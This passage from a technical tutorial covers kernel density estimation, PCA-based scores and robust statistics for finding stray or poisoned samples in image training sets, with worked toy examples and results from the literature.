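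Screening a training set with RecOE requires examples of the anomalies being sought. Supplying them is feasible for stray images from another source, since other collections are easy to obtain, but much harder for poisoned samples, because the poisoner chooses their form. RecOE also fine-tunes the network on the data it treats as normal, so any poison already in the training set would help define the normal subspace.

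## Kernel density estimates: computing them and choosing the bandwidth

KDE assumes very little about the shape of the data, so it can represent the empty gap around candidate A, which PCA missed. Murray Rosenblatt proposed the idea in 1956 and Emanuel Parzen developed it in 1962, which is why the term "Parzen windows" often appears in older texts. The results depend heavily on one setting, the bandwidth, and the method needs enormous amounts of data when the points have many coordinates.

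### The estimator

Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the reference points, each with $d$ coordinates. With a Gaussian kernel, the density estimate at a point $z$ is

$$\hat f(z) = \frac{1}{n\,(2\pi h^2)^{d/2}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

Each term in the sum is a bell-shaped bump over one reference point. The bandwidth $h$ is the standard deviation of the bump, and the factor in front makes the total probability equal 1. *Density Estimation*, course notes from Carnegie Mellon, describes the choice of kernel (the bump's shape) as "not crucial" but the choice of bandwidth as important. The anomaly score is $-\log \hat f(z)$, which is high where the data are sparse.

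The formula causes trouble if a program evaluates it literally. Take the six reference points from the PCA example and use only their positions along the first principal direction, which are -4, -3, -2, 2, 3 and 4. With $h = 0.5$, candidate C at position 12 is 16 bandwidths from its nearest neighbour, so the largest term in its sum is $e^{-128}$. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero. Any point further out also gets zero, and the two can no longer be ranked. The remedy is to compute the logarithm directly. Write $a_i = -\lVert z - z_i\rVert^2 / 2h^2$ and let $M$ be the largest of the $a_i$. Then

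$$\log \hat f(z) = M + \log \sum_{i} \exp(a_i - M) - \log n - \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi h^2)$$

The largest term in the sum is now exactly 1, so the sum cannot round to zero. The log-density for C is -130.0. Programmers call this the log-sum-exp trick, and most numerical libraries have a function for it.

The density at a sample in the reference set needs one more correction, because the estimate includes the sample's own bump, which peaks there. At position 4, that bump contributes 0.133 of the estimated 0.151. The leave-one-out density drops the bump and divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which gives 0.022. Without this correction, a narrow bandwidth would give every training sample nearly the same score.

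On network features, people usually fit a separate estimate to each class, so that the sum runs only over reference samples with the same label. The label of a new input is unknown, so the detector has to use the class that the network predicts, but someone screening a training set can use the given label. Separate estimates also need much less computation, reducing the number of kernel values for ImageNet-1K from 1.6 trillion to 1.6 billion.

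Raw densities can't be compared between classes, because a class of varied pictures has lower densities throughout. One solution, described in work from Carnegie Mellon, is to turn the density into a p-value. To do this, we add the candidate to the reference set, compute the density at every point, and take the share of points whose density is no higher than the candidate's. If the candidate comes from the same distribution as the rest, its p-value will be 5% or lower at most 5% of the time, however poor the density estimate is. Candidate A has the lowest density of seven points, so its p-value is 1/7, the smallest possible with six reference points.

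### Choosing the bandwidth

When $h$ is very small, the nearest reference point contributes almost all of the sum, so ranking by density is nearly the same as ranking by distance to the nearest neighbour. The estimate becomes a row of spikes, one at each reference point. With $h = 0.1$, a new point at 3.5, midway between two reference points, has a density of 0.000005, compared with 0.66 at either of them.

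When $h$ is very large, $e^{-u}$ is close to $1-u$, so the sum depends only on the average squared distance to the reference points. That average equals the squared distance from their mean plus a constant. KDE therefore ranks samples by their distance from the mean and loses its advantage over simpler methods.

The quickest way to choose a value in between is a rule of thumb. For one-dimensional data it is

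$$h = 1.06\,\sigma\,n^{-1/5}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, or the interquartile range divided by 1.34 if that is smaller. The formula minimises the expected squared error when the data follow a normal distribution. Sheather (2004) traces such rules to work on histograms in the 1970s and credits Bernard Silverman's 1986 textbook with popularising them for KDE. In several dimensions, a similar rule, which Quantargo reproduces from the documentation of the R language, multiplies each coordinate's standard deviation by $n^{-1/(d+4)}$.

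The second approach tries many bandwidths and keeps the one under which the reference points best predict one another. It maximises the leave-one-out log-likelihood,

$$L(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \hat f_{-i}(z_i)$$

where $\hat f_{-i}$ is the density estimate without point $i$. Leaving each point out is essential here. Otherwise the likelihood grows without limit as $h$ shrinks, because every point's own bump gets taller.

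| Bandwidth | Density at A | Lowest leave-one-out density of a reference point | Leave-one-out log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $2\times10^{-87}$ | $2\times10^{-22}$ | -300.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.00009 | 0.022 | -21.6 |
| 1.25 | 0.036 | 0.064 | -15.7 |
| 2.5 | 0.079 | 0.055 | -16.6 |

The rule of thumb gives a bandwidth of about 2.5 for the six points. It treats the two clusters as a single wide bell curve, which fills in the gap between them and makes A look more normal than the outermost reference points. The likelihood peaks at a bandwidth near 1.25, where the density at A is still lower than at every reference point. A bandwidth of 0.5 separates A more sharply but predicts the reference points less well.

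Outliers in the reference set can make the likelihood method give too large a bandwidth. Adding C to the six points raises the best bandwidth from about 1.25 to about 5.4, because narrow bumps give an isolated point a hugely negative log-density, which drags down the sum being maximized. At 5.4, A has a higher density than any reference point. It therefore makes sense to leave out the most extreme samples, such as those with the largest $T^2$, when choosing $h$, and to score them afterwards.

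Another form of cross-validation, which minimises squared error instead of maximising likelihood, has the opposite problem. According to Carnegie Mellon, it picks a bandwidth of zero when the data contain duplicates. Collections from the open internet often contain the same picture several times, so removing exact copies first is an easy precaution.

Statisticians do not agree on the best way to choose the bandwidth. Carnegie Mellon prefers cross-validation to rules of thumb because the true density may not be smooth. Jones et al. (1996) recommended a third approach, which estimates the density's curvature from the data and plugs it into the formula for the ideal bandwidth. But van der Walt and Barnard compared methods on pattern-recognition tasks with many dimensions and found Silverman's rule of thumb competitive on most of them. When ranking samples, it is reasonable to check whether the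 top of the list changes at half and double the chosen bandwidth.

### Density inside the subspace, error outside it

With $h = 0.5$, the density at A is about 0.00009. Candidate B lies directly above a reference point, and projecting it onto the first principal direction discards its height, so it lands at position 3, where the density is 0.169. KDE inside the subspace therefore catches A and misses B, while the reconstruction error does the opposite.

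The two scores add up naturally. Split a vector into its coordinates inside the principal subspace, $t = U^\top(z-\mu)$, and the residual outside it, whose length is the reconstruction error $e(z)$. Suppose that the residual is independent of $t$ and follows a normal distribution with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every discarded direction. The density of the whole vector is then the density of $t$ times the density of the residual, and taking logarithms gives

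$$-\log \hat f(z) = -\log \hat f(t) + \frac{e(z)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

$\sigma^2$ is the average of the discarded eigenvalues. Ruff and colleagues note that PCA is the best fit of a particular Gaussian model. The formula therefore keeps that model outside the subspace and replaces it with a KDE inside. In the six-point example, $\sigma^2$ is 0.02, and the scores without the constant are as follows.

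| Point | $-\log \hat f(t)$ | $e^2/2\sigma^2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.3 | 0 | 9.3 |
| B | 1.8 | 100 | 101.8 |
| C | 130.0 | 0 | 130.0 |
| Reference points (leave-one-out density) | 3.1 to 3.8 | 0.25 to 1 | 4.1 |

All three candidates now score well above the reference points. For a training set, the procedure is:

1. Scale each feature vector to length 1, and fit PCA to each class.
2. Compute each sample's reconstruction error.
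3. Divide each kept coordinate by its standard deviation, choose $h$, and compute the leave-one-out log-density.
4. Add the two terms and rank the samples within each class.

The residuals of network features may be far from normally distributed, with a few very large values. The squared error would then dominate the sum, so it is safer to rank the samples on each term separately and flag those near the top of either list. Because the formula depends on its two assumptions, only a test on known anomalies can show how well it works for a given network.

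### Why density estimation fails in many dimensions

For smooth densities and the best possible bandwidth, the mean squared error of KDE shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$. Work from Carnegie Mellon shows that no other estimator improves on this rate if we know only that the density is smooth. To cut the error to a tenth, we need about 18 times as much data in one dimension and 1,000 times as much in eight.

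*The curse of dimensionality*, a chapter of online course notes, calculates how many points a kernel density estimate needs in higher dimensions to match the error bound for 100 points in one dimension. Ignoring constants, it needs 251 points in two dimensions, 3,981 in five and 63,096 in eight. Extending the same formula to 512 dimensions, the size of the feature vectors in a small image network, gives about $10^{206}$ points. By this standard, the 5,000 training images in a CIFAR-10 class are enough for about five dimensions, and the 1,300 or so in an ImageNet class are enough for fewer than four.

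Points spread out as dimensions are added. An accurate density estimate at a point needs several reference points nearby, but in a high-dimensional space even the nearest one is usually far away. A narrow bandwidth then makes the sum of kernels nearly zero, and a wide one smooths out detail in the density.

These figures may be too pessimistic for anomaly detection, which requires a good ranking more than an accurate density. *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates* (1991) reports that the required sample sizes are substantially smaller if we measure absolute instead of squared error. According to Carnegie Mellon, KDE with any fixed bandwidth quickly converges to a blurred version of the true density, at a rate that doesn't depend on the dimension. A blurred density may be enough to find where most of the data lie. But it is unclear how to choose the bandwidth, and too large a bandwidth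 reduces the method to ranking points by distance from the mean.

The usual remedy is to reduce the dimension first, as the combined score does. However, the usual advice on how many directions to keep leaves far too many for KDE. Guan and colleagues, for example, kept 256 for ResNet50. One compromise is to use only the first five or so directions in the density term and treat the rest as residual. The residual term should then divide each squared coordinate by its own eigenvalue rather than by a shared $\sigma^2$, because the middle directions vary much more than the last ones.

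Either way, the reduction loses information. If a small group of anomalies differs from the rest in a discarded direction, the residual measures only the size of the difference. A hundred samples that deviate in the same direction can have the same residuals as a hundred that deviate in different directions, although the first group is much more suspicious.

### Kernel PCA with no components is KDE

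Kernel PCA has a close connection to KDE. Hoffmann (2005), in *Spherical potential*, derived it by asking what happens if we keep no principal directions at all. The reconstruction of every point is then simply the mean of the mapped data, $\bar\phi$, and the squared error is the squared distance to that mean. Written with the kernel function, it is

$$\lVert \phi(z) - \bar\phi \rVert^2 = k(z,z) - \frac{2}{n}\sum_i k(z,z_i) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i,z_j)$$

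For a Gaussian kernel, $k(z,z)$ is always 1, and the last term is the same for every $z$. Only the middle term varies, and it is a negative multiple of the density estimate, so ranking points from highest to lowest error gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest density. The kernel's constant $\gamma$ equals $1/(2h^2)$, so a bandwidth of $h = 0.5$ means $\gamma = 2$.

In the six-point example, this squared error is 0.773 at position 3 and 1.197 at both A and C. Its upper limit here is about 1.197, and A and C are so close to it that their errors differ only in the fourth decimal place. The log-density has no such limit, and its values at A and C are far apart, at -9.3 and -130.0. This difference between the two measures matters if someone averages the score with others or stores it at low precision.

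Keeping components changes the ranking. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's formula, the error is the distance to the mean minus the squares of the point's coordinates along the components. A point far from the mean can therefore still have a small error if it lies in a direction in which the mapped reference data vary a lot. In *Kernel PCA for novelty detection* (2007), Hoffmann used this error to measure novelty and drew boundaries around two-dimensional rings and spirals. Kernel PCA is thus a family of scores with KDE at one end, and the number of components is one more setting to choose.

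Fang and colleagues found that their approximate mappings detected foreign images better than exact computation with the kernel matrix did, and with far less computation.

### An early test on altered images

The best-known early use of KDE on network features was a detector for adversarial examples. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that the attacker's alterations push an image away from the region where natural images lie. They computed the density of each image's features in the last hidden layer, using the training images of the class that the network predicted. (Their kernel lacks the 2 in the denominator, so their bandwidth is $\sqrt{2}$ times the $h$ used here.)

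A second score covers images that lie close to the wrong class, where density might not help. It measures how much the network's output varies when dropout switches off random units. A logistic regression trained on normal and altered images combines this score with the density score.

Feinman and colleagues tested the detector with four kinds of attack on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Depending on the attack, 90.5% to 98.5% of altered images on MNIST and 70.1% to 98.8% on CIFAR-10 had a lower density than their originals. With randomly noised images included in the normal class, the combined detector reached an AUROC of 92.59% on MNIST, 85.54% on CIFAR-10 and 90.20% on SVHN.

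In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested the density score with a strong attack of their own that made no attempt to evade the detector. The score worked on MNIST but failed on CIFAR, where the altered image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time, so no density threshold could have worked.

This is nearly the opposite of what Feinman and colleagues reported for another attack by the same two researchers, which lowered the density of 92.4% of CIFAR-10 images. The experiments differ in at least two ways. Feinman and colleagues used a variant that changes a few pixels a lot, whereas Carlini and Wagner spread small changes over the whole image and looked for the closest altered image that fooled the network. Feinman and colleagues' network also had an accuracy of 82.6%, compared with 91.5% for Carlini and Wagner's. Either difference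 could explain the reversal, so the success of a density score seems to depend on details that its user may not control.

Carlini and Wagner think the detector did better on MNIST because it is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier on network features, which works well for simple images of digits. Their result concerns inputs to a finished model, but when screening training data, too, good results on MNIST are weak evidence that a density score will work on photographs.

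### One channel at a time

Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020), in *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation*, avoided the curse of dimensionality by estimating only one-dimensional densities. Each layer of an image network consists of channels, each responding to one kind of pattern. They averaged each channel's response over the image to a single number and fitted a separate KDE to each channel of every layer. They set the bandwidths from nearest-neighbour distances. They used 5,000 randomly chosen training images as the reference set, and the exact number made little difference.

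Estimating a separate density for each channel ignores how channels vary together. To make up for this, the method weights the channels with a logistic regression trained to distinguish normal training images from adversarially altered copies. The density estimates use no class labels, so the method also works for networks that aren't classifiers.

For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC ranged from 98.31% to 99.01% across four collections of foreign images. Erdil and colleagues also tested which part of the design mattered. The figures below are for a network trained on CIFAR-100, averaged over the same four collections. FPR95 is the percentage of foreign images accepted as normal.

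| Density model | All channels of a layer together | Each channel separately |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 24.5 | 9.6 |
| KDE | 30.0 | 8.7 |

With all the channels together, KDE did worse than a Gaussian. Estimating each channel separately brought most of the improvement, and KDE's flexibility then gave it a slight lead over the Gaussian. We would expect this from the convergence rates. On CIFAR-10, however, KDE did slightly better on whole layers than on separate channels.

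The method also worked for a network that outlines anatomical structures in brain scans. With training scans from one collection, its AUROC for detecting scans from three other collections ranged from 90.42% to 96.77%. KDE on the raw images scored between 17.21% and 62.12%. An AUROC of 17% means that it usually rated scans from another collection as more normal than scans from the training collection.

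The normal images used to train the weights must be free of poisoned samples, because the regression learns to accept any that are included. The regression also learns from altered copies of images. Erdil and colleagues showed that the same channels tend to respond to these copies and to foreign images, but they did not test mislabelled or poisoned samples. A screener could instead add up the channels' log-densities without weights, but would lose some accuracy.

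### Density in latent spaces

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, asked whether density fails as an anomaly score because it is the wrong thing to measure or because people estimate it badly. Using the 512 features of a ResNet-18, also called its latent representation, they compared KDE with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn noise into realistic data and also provides a way to compute a density. The table gives the AUROC first for foreign images that resemble the training data, then for those that differ more.

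| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | 59.6 / 60.8 | 55.3 / 55.3 | 50.7 / 50.8 |
| Gaussian with independent features | 69.2 / 75.4 | 70.5 / 67.2 | 70.9 / 77.2 |
| Diffusion model | 87.3 / 91.7 | 76.2 / 79.4 | 52.2 / 63.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 |

Plain KDE was barely better than chance. The diffusion model came close to the best existing detectors on CIFAR-10, so density in feature space can be a useful score if the estimate is good enough. On ImageNet-200 the diffusion model did worse than a simple Gaussian, and Järve and colleagues suspect it was too small for 200 classes. Training it also took over three hours on a GPU for each CIFAR data set, while KDE took less than a minute on a laptop.

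The nearest-neighbour row shows that the number of dimensions does not fully explain KDE's failure. With a small enough bandwidth, KDE ranks samples by distance to the nearest reference point, so it should do about as well as a nearest-neighbour detector on the same data. One likely difference is that the nearest-neighbour detector scales every vector to length 1, which Järve and colleagues do not mention doing for KDE. Guan and colleagues found that, without scaling, foreign images tend to lie closer to the mean, where a wide kernel gives a high density. Anyone who tries KDE on network features should scale the vectors first and compare the result with a nearest-neighbour score.

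### Whether low density means anomalous

A more basic objection is that density depends on the scale on which we measure the data. Suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute. The density is 0.90 at 0.1 minutes and 0.37 at one minute, so the longer wait looks more anomalous. If we record the logarithm of the waiting time instead, the densities are 0.09 and 0.37, and the shorter wait looks more anomalous. The events and their probabilities are the same in both cases. Järve and colleagues give an example with a similar reversal.

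Rotating the data or rescaling the coordinates changes all true densities by the same factor, so the samples keep their ranking by density. Non-linear changes can alter that ranking, and a feature vector is the result of many non-linear steps, with each layer of the network giving a different set of coordinates. Scaling vectors to length 1 is also a non-linear change, which is partly why it can alter the results so much.

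Another difficulty is that in high-dimensional data, typical points are not the densest ones. If a vector has 512 independent coordinates, each with a standard normal distribution, the density is highest at the origin, but nearly all samples lie between 20 and 25 units away, where the density is lower by a factor of about $10^{111}$. A vector of zeros would therefore get the best possible score, although the distribution almost never produces anything like it. Järve and colleagues cite earlier work in which generative models trained on pixels assigned higher densities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

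A partial remedy for this second difficulty is to flag samples with unusually high as well as unusually low density, compared with the leave-one-out densities of the reference set. Reducing the dimension also helps. With five coordinates instead of 512, the density at the origin is only about 12 times the density at a typical distance, so a low-density score can mislead much less.

Järve and colleagues answer the objection about coordinates with a theorem. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible score for telling anomalies from normal samples is the ratio of their densities, $p_{\text{anomalous}}(z)/p_{\text{normal}}(z)$. If anomalies are spread evenly over the space, the numerator is constant, so ranking by low normal density gives the highest possible AUROC.

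A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, but it can make evenly spread anomalies uneven. Ranking samples by density in a feature space therefore assumes that anomalies are roughly uniform in that space. Järve and colleagues suspect that a suitable space always exists but leave the question to future work. Even if it does, finding it would require knowing something about the anomalies.

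The assumption may be reasonable for stray images from many different sources, but it is much harder to justify for poisoned samples, because the attacker chooses their positions.

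## Screening a training set that may already be contaminated

The examples so far used six clean reference points and separate candidates. When a training set serves as its own reference set, one stray sample among thousands does little harm, but a group of similar anomalies can do much more because each member makes the others look ordinary.

### Three copies of one anomaly

Candidate B, at (3, 2), had a reconstruction error of 2 when we fitted PCA to only the six clean points. Now suppose the training set already contains one, two or three copies of B. The table shows the results of fitting PCA with $k=1$, and a two-dimensional KDE with a bandwidth of 0.5, to the whole set. The densities are leave-one-out.

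| Copies of (3, 2) | Error of each copy | Highest error of a clean point | Density at each copy | Highest density at a clean point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.69 | 0.00003 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.091 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.19 | 0.159 | 0.018 |

Three copies move the mean from (0, 0) to (1, 0.67) and tilt the first principal direction by almost ten degrees. The error of the copies falls to 0.98, while the errors of the clean points (3, -0.2) and (4, 0.1) rise to 1.19 and 1.07. A reviewer who could inspect only two samples would pick those two clean points.

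Statisticians call the two effects masking and swamping. Masking occurs when outliers affect a fitted model so strongly that it no longer reveals them, and swamping occurs when good points appear to be outliers (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017, *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*). PCA is prone to both because it minimises squared distances, which gives distant points a disproportionate influence on the subspace. Choosing a different $k$ does not reliably fix this, because even a single outlier can change every singular value (the square roots of the eigenvalues, up to a constant), including those that would be near zero in clean data (Paffenroth, Kay and Servi, 2018, *Robust PCA for Anomaly Detection in Cyber Networks*).

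KDE fails with as few as two copies of an anomaly. The leave-one-out density excludes a copy's own kernel, but the other copies are at exactly the same point and raise the density there. With three copies, that density is 0.159, compared with 0.018 at the clean point (-3, -0.2), so the anomalies look far more normal than any clean point. The clean points keep nearly the same densities relative to one another, so swamping is not the problem here.

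In higher dimensions, a shift shared by a group of samples can have no effect on their reconstruction error. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the samples is shifted by a distance $\delta$ along a direction that PCA would normally discard. This adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2$ to the variance in that direction. If the total variance there exceeds the smallest eigenvalue that PCA would otherwise keep, the direction becomes part of the principal subspace, and the shift no longer contributes to the error.

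For example, suppose a discarded direction has variance 1 and the smallest kept eigenvalue is 5. PCA will start to keep that direction if a group making up 5% of the data is shifted along it by more than about 9 standard deviations. A group making up 0.5% needs a shift of about 28. If an attacker labels 250 poisoned images "cat", those images make up 0.5% of a training set of 50,000 but 5% of a class of 5,000. Fitting PCA to each class separately usually improves detection, but it also makes it easier for such a group to change which directions are kept.

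### Scoring samples without themselves

The simplest remedy is to leave each sample out of the model that scores it. The leave-one-out density already does this for KDE, but PCA needs a new subspace for every sample, which is slow for large sets. Cross-fitting is faster. We split the data into, say, five parts, fit the detector to four, score the fifth, and repeat until every sample has a score.

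*Outliagnostics* (2019), a paper on visualising outliers, notes that a single outlier is easy to detect when it is left out, but multiple outliers can mask one another. In the example, leaving out one copy and refitting PCA to the other eight points gives that copy an error of 1.19, still lower than the 1.41 for the clean point (3, -0.2) when it is left out instead. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) reports that masking also affects other diagnostics that delete one point at a time, such as Cook's distance in regression.

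Cross-fitting has the same weakness. If we split 250 similar poisoned samples at random into five parts, each model still learns from about 200 of them. Splitting by source may help, because samples from the same website or contributor then cannot influence the model that scores them, though a group spread over many sources still can. Removing exact duplicates would solve the toy example, since a single copy is easy to find, but near-duplicates could have almost the same effect as exact ones.

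### A small trusted set

If we fit the detector only to trusted data, contamination in the training set cannot distort it. With the six clean points as the reference set, all three copies have an error of 2 and a density of 0.00003.

The trusted samples must come from the same distribution as the legitimate training data. If they were all studio photographs, for example, ordinary snapshots would look anomalous. Drawing samples at random from the training set and checking them by hand is safer, but checkers can miss clean-label poisons. If 0.5% of the training set is poisoned, a random draw of 2,000 samples contains about ten poisoned ones.

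A small trusted set also limits the model. PCA cannot find more directions than there are trusted samples, and KDE needs far more data than PCA. One compromise is to fit a robust model to the large, suspect set and use the trusted set to choose the threshold.

### Trimming and robust PCA

Repeatedly fitting PCA and dropping the samples with the highest errors can only correct a fit that already ranks most of the anomalies above the clean points. In the example, it makes matters worse. Suppose we drop three points each time and then rescore all nine. The first round drops two clean points and one copy. The second drops all three clean points on the right and brings back the dropped copy. After the next fit, the copies have an error of 0.03, and further rounds change nothing.

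A robust method must not depend on that first fit. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which Rousseeuw introduced, selects the $h$ points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, a measure of how much space the points occupy. With $h=6$, the clean points have a determinant of 0.19. The next-best subset, the three copies and the three clean points on the right, has a determinant of 0.34. The MCD therefore selects the clean points without needing labels.

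Checking every subset is impossible for large data sets, so a faster algorithm starts from many small random subsets and improves each one. $h$ sets the breakdown value, the smallest share of samples whose replacement can push the estimate arbitrarily far off. Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend an $h$ near half the sample size if heavy contamination is likely, which gives a breakdown value of about 50%, and around three quarters otherwise, which gives about 25%. If contamination stays below the breakdown value, the error is bounded but can still be large enough to spoil a ranking.

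The MCD needs more samples than dimensions, preferably five times as many, and Rousseeuw and Hubert suggest other methods above about 20 dimensions. It therefore can't be applied directly to the 2,048 features of a ResNet50. ROBPCA, a robust form of PCA, first reduces the dimension by looking for directions in which a robust measure of spread is large, and then applies ideas from the MCD. On spectra of 180 archaeological glass vessels, each measured at 750 wavelengths, it revealed many outliers that ordinary PCA did not, because they had tilted the ordinary PCA subspace towards themselves.

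Rousseeuw and Hubert plot each sample's reconstruction error against its robust distance within the subspace, the counterpart of $T^2$. Samples that are high on both are the most likely to have tilted an ordinary PCA fit. If the robust and ordinary distances nearly agree, ordinary PCA is probably adequate, but samples with large differences between the two need investigation.

*Thresholding based Efficient Outlier Robust PCA* (Cherapanamjeri, Jain and Netrapalli, 2017) also uses both the error outside the subspace and the position inside it, but trims points on them repeatedly, refitting the subspace each time. It uses both because outliers too small to affect the subspace have large errors, while those large enough to pull one of its directions toward them have unusually long projections along that direction. Its running time matches that of ordinary PCA up to logarithmic factors.

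### Splitting the data into low-rank and sparse parts

A different approach treats robust PCA as a problem of splitting a matrix. Put the feature vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $M$, and look for a sum $M = L + S$. Here $L$ has low rank, meaning that its columns lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and $S$ is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. The usual method solves

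$$\min_{L,S}\ \lVert L\rVert_* + \lambda \lVert S\rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to } M = L+S$$

where $\lVert L\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $L$ and $\lVert S\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $S$. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two terms. A standard theoretical choice is $1/\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$ for an $m \times n$ matrix, but Paffenroth and colleagues found that tuning $\lambda$ on known attacks greatly improved the detection of hostile network traffic. The tuned detector also found a kind of attack that was not in its training data, with a false alarm rate close to zero.

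This version suits samples with a few corrupted entries, such as a record with one wrong field. A foreign or poisoned image may change the entire feature vector. For that case, Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, replace $\lVert S\rVert_1$ with the sum of the lengths of the columns, which encourages whole columns to be zero. The columns that are not zero are the anomalies. They prove that the method recovers the correct subspace and identifies every anomaly outside it if the contamination $\gamma$ is small enough:

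$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{9}{121\,\mu k}$$

The quantity $\mu$ measures how unevenly the clean samples determine the subspace. It is 1 in the best case and larger when only a few clean samples vary in some direction. This condition assumes that the clean samples lie exactly in the subspace. With noise, the constant falls from 9/121 to 9/1024 and the recovery is only approximate. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues guarantee success up to $\gamma = 1/(128\mu^2 k)$. The table gives the corresponding contamination for $\mu = 1$.

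| Guarantee | $k=1$ | $k=10$ | $k=256$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Pursuit, no noise | 6.9% | 0.74% | 0.029% |
| Outlier Pursuit, with noise | 0.87% | 0.088% | 0.0034% |
| Cherapanamjeri and colleagues | 0.78% | 0.078% | 0.0031% |
| No method can succeed in the worst case | 50% | 9.1% | 0.39% |

The last row follows from an argument by Xu and colleagues. If anomalies make up at least $1/(k+1)$ of the data, they can look just like one more direction of normal variation, and no algorithm can determine which samples are authentic. Guan and colleagues kept $k = 256$ directions for ResNet50, and 250 poisoned samples in 50,000 are enough to exceed the limit for that $k$.

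These guarantees hold even for anomalies in the worst possible positions, so the methods may work at much higher contamination when the anomalies are accidental. Still, robust PCA should be more reliable with few directions than with many. Xu and colleagues also cite work showing that several older methods, including some that trim iteratively, have breakdown points inversely proportional to the number of dimensions.

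A milder approach is to limit extreme values instead of removing samples. In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure how far each feature usually lies from its mean and clip values beyond a chosen percentile. For a nearest-neighbour detector on ImageNet-1K, this reduced the share of iNaturalist images accepted as normal by 5.65 percentage points. Clipping can reduce the influence of a few extreme vectors, but it would not change a tight group of vectors whose features all lie within the usual range.

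### Robust kernel density estimation

An ordinary KDE gives every reference point the same weight, $1/n$. *Robust Kernel Density Estimation* (Kim and Scott, 2011) gives less weight to points in sparse areas. A KDE is the mean of the mapped points in the space that kernel PCA uses, and the paper replaces that mean with a robust one. The algorithm computes a density estimate, measures how far each mapped point lies from it, reduces the weights of the distant points, and repeats until the estimate settles. Each round compares every pair of points, which takes a lot of computation for large data sets.

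The method assumes that the anomalies overlap little with the normal data, are spread out, and make up less than half of the sample. The second assumption is the weak point for poisoned data. Kim and Scott warn that a concentrated group of anomalies "may look like a mode" of the normal data. In the example, the three copies have the highest density, so robust KDE would give them at least as much weight as any clean point.

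Kim and Scott added anomalies to 15 data sets, up to about 23% of the sample. Robust KDE detected anomalies significantly better than ordinary KDE only when anomalies made up at least about 17% of the sample. Without contamination, ordinary KDE tended to do better, although the difference was not quite significant. These results give little reason to expect robust KDE to outperform ordinary KDE on a training set with 0.5% contamination.

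Later methods make different assumptions. Vandermeulen and Scott (2014), in *Robust Kernel Density Estimation by Scaling and Projection in Hilbert Space*, shift weight towards dense regions and prove that their estimate approaches the clean density under certain conditions on the contamination. If the contaminating samples form a tight group, this shift increases their weight when it should reduce it.

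The estimator in *Robust Kernel Density Estimation with Median-of-Means principle* (2020) could in principle withstand a tight group of anomalies. Median-of-means splits the data at random into blocks, computes an estimate for each, and takes the median. If most blocks contain no anomalies, a group in the remaining blocks cannot raise the median much. But with 250 anomalies in 50,000 samples, guaranteeing that most blocks contain none requires more than 500 blocks, each with fewer than 100 samples. A KDE from so few samples would be very noisy in more than a few dimensions.

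### Choosing a threshold

A threshold set by the review budget, such as the 500th highest score, requires no assumptions, but it provides no estimate of how many of the 500 samples are anomalies or how many anomalies score below the threshold.

People also flag scores that lie a set number of standard deviations above the mean. Anomalies can mask themselves here too, because they inflate both the mean and the standard deviation. Rousseeuw and Hubert give five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 63.1 and 6.28. The fourth has a misplaced decimal point, yet it lies only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, below the common cut-off of 2.5. If we replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the typical distance from the median, the 1.79 becomes 1,277.5.

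A quantile of trusted scores has a clearer meaning. If 5% of a large trusted set scores above the threshold, about 5% of the clean training samples should too, provided they come from the same distribution. The model that scores a sample, whether trusted or training, should not have been fitted to that sample, because a model fits its own data better than new data.

A false alarm rate of 5% may sound low, but anomalies are rare. Take a training set of 50,000 with 250 poisoned samples and a detector that catches 95% of them:

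| | Samples | Share flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 250 | 95% | about 238 |
| Clean | 49,750 | 5% | about 2,488 |
| Total | 50,000 | | about 2,725 |

Only about 9% of the flagged samples are poisoned, so a reviewer has to read about eleven to find one, compared with 200 when reading samples at random. Deleting everything flagged would remove 5% of the clean data and still leave about 12 poisoned samples. For half of the flagged samples to be poisoned, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5% with no loss of recall.

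### Conformal p-values

Conformal inference, a family of methods that turn any score into a statistical guarantee, makes the comparison with trusted data more precise. Set aside $n$ trusted samples that played no part in fitting the detector, and call them the calibration set. The p-value of a sample $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{calibration scores} \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

As with the density p-values described earlier, a normal sample has at most a 5% chance of a p-value of 5% or lower.

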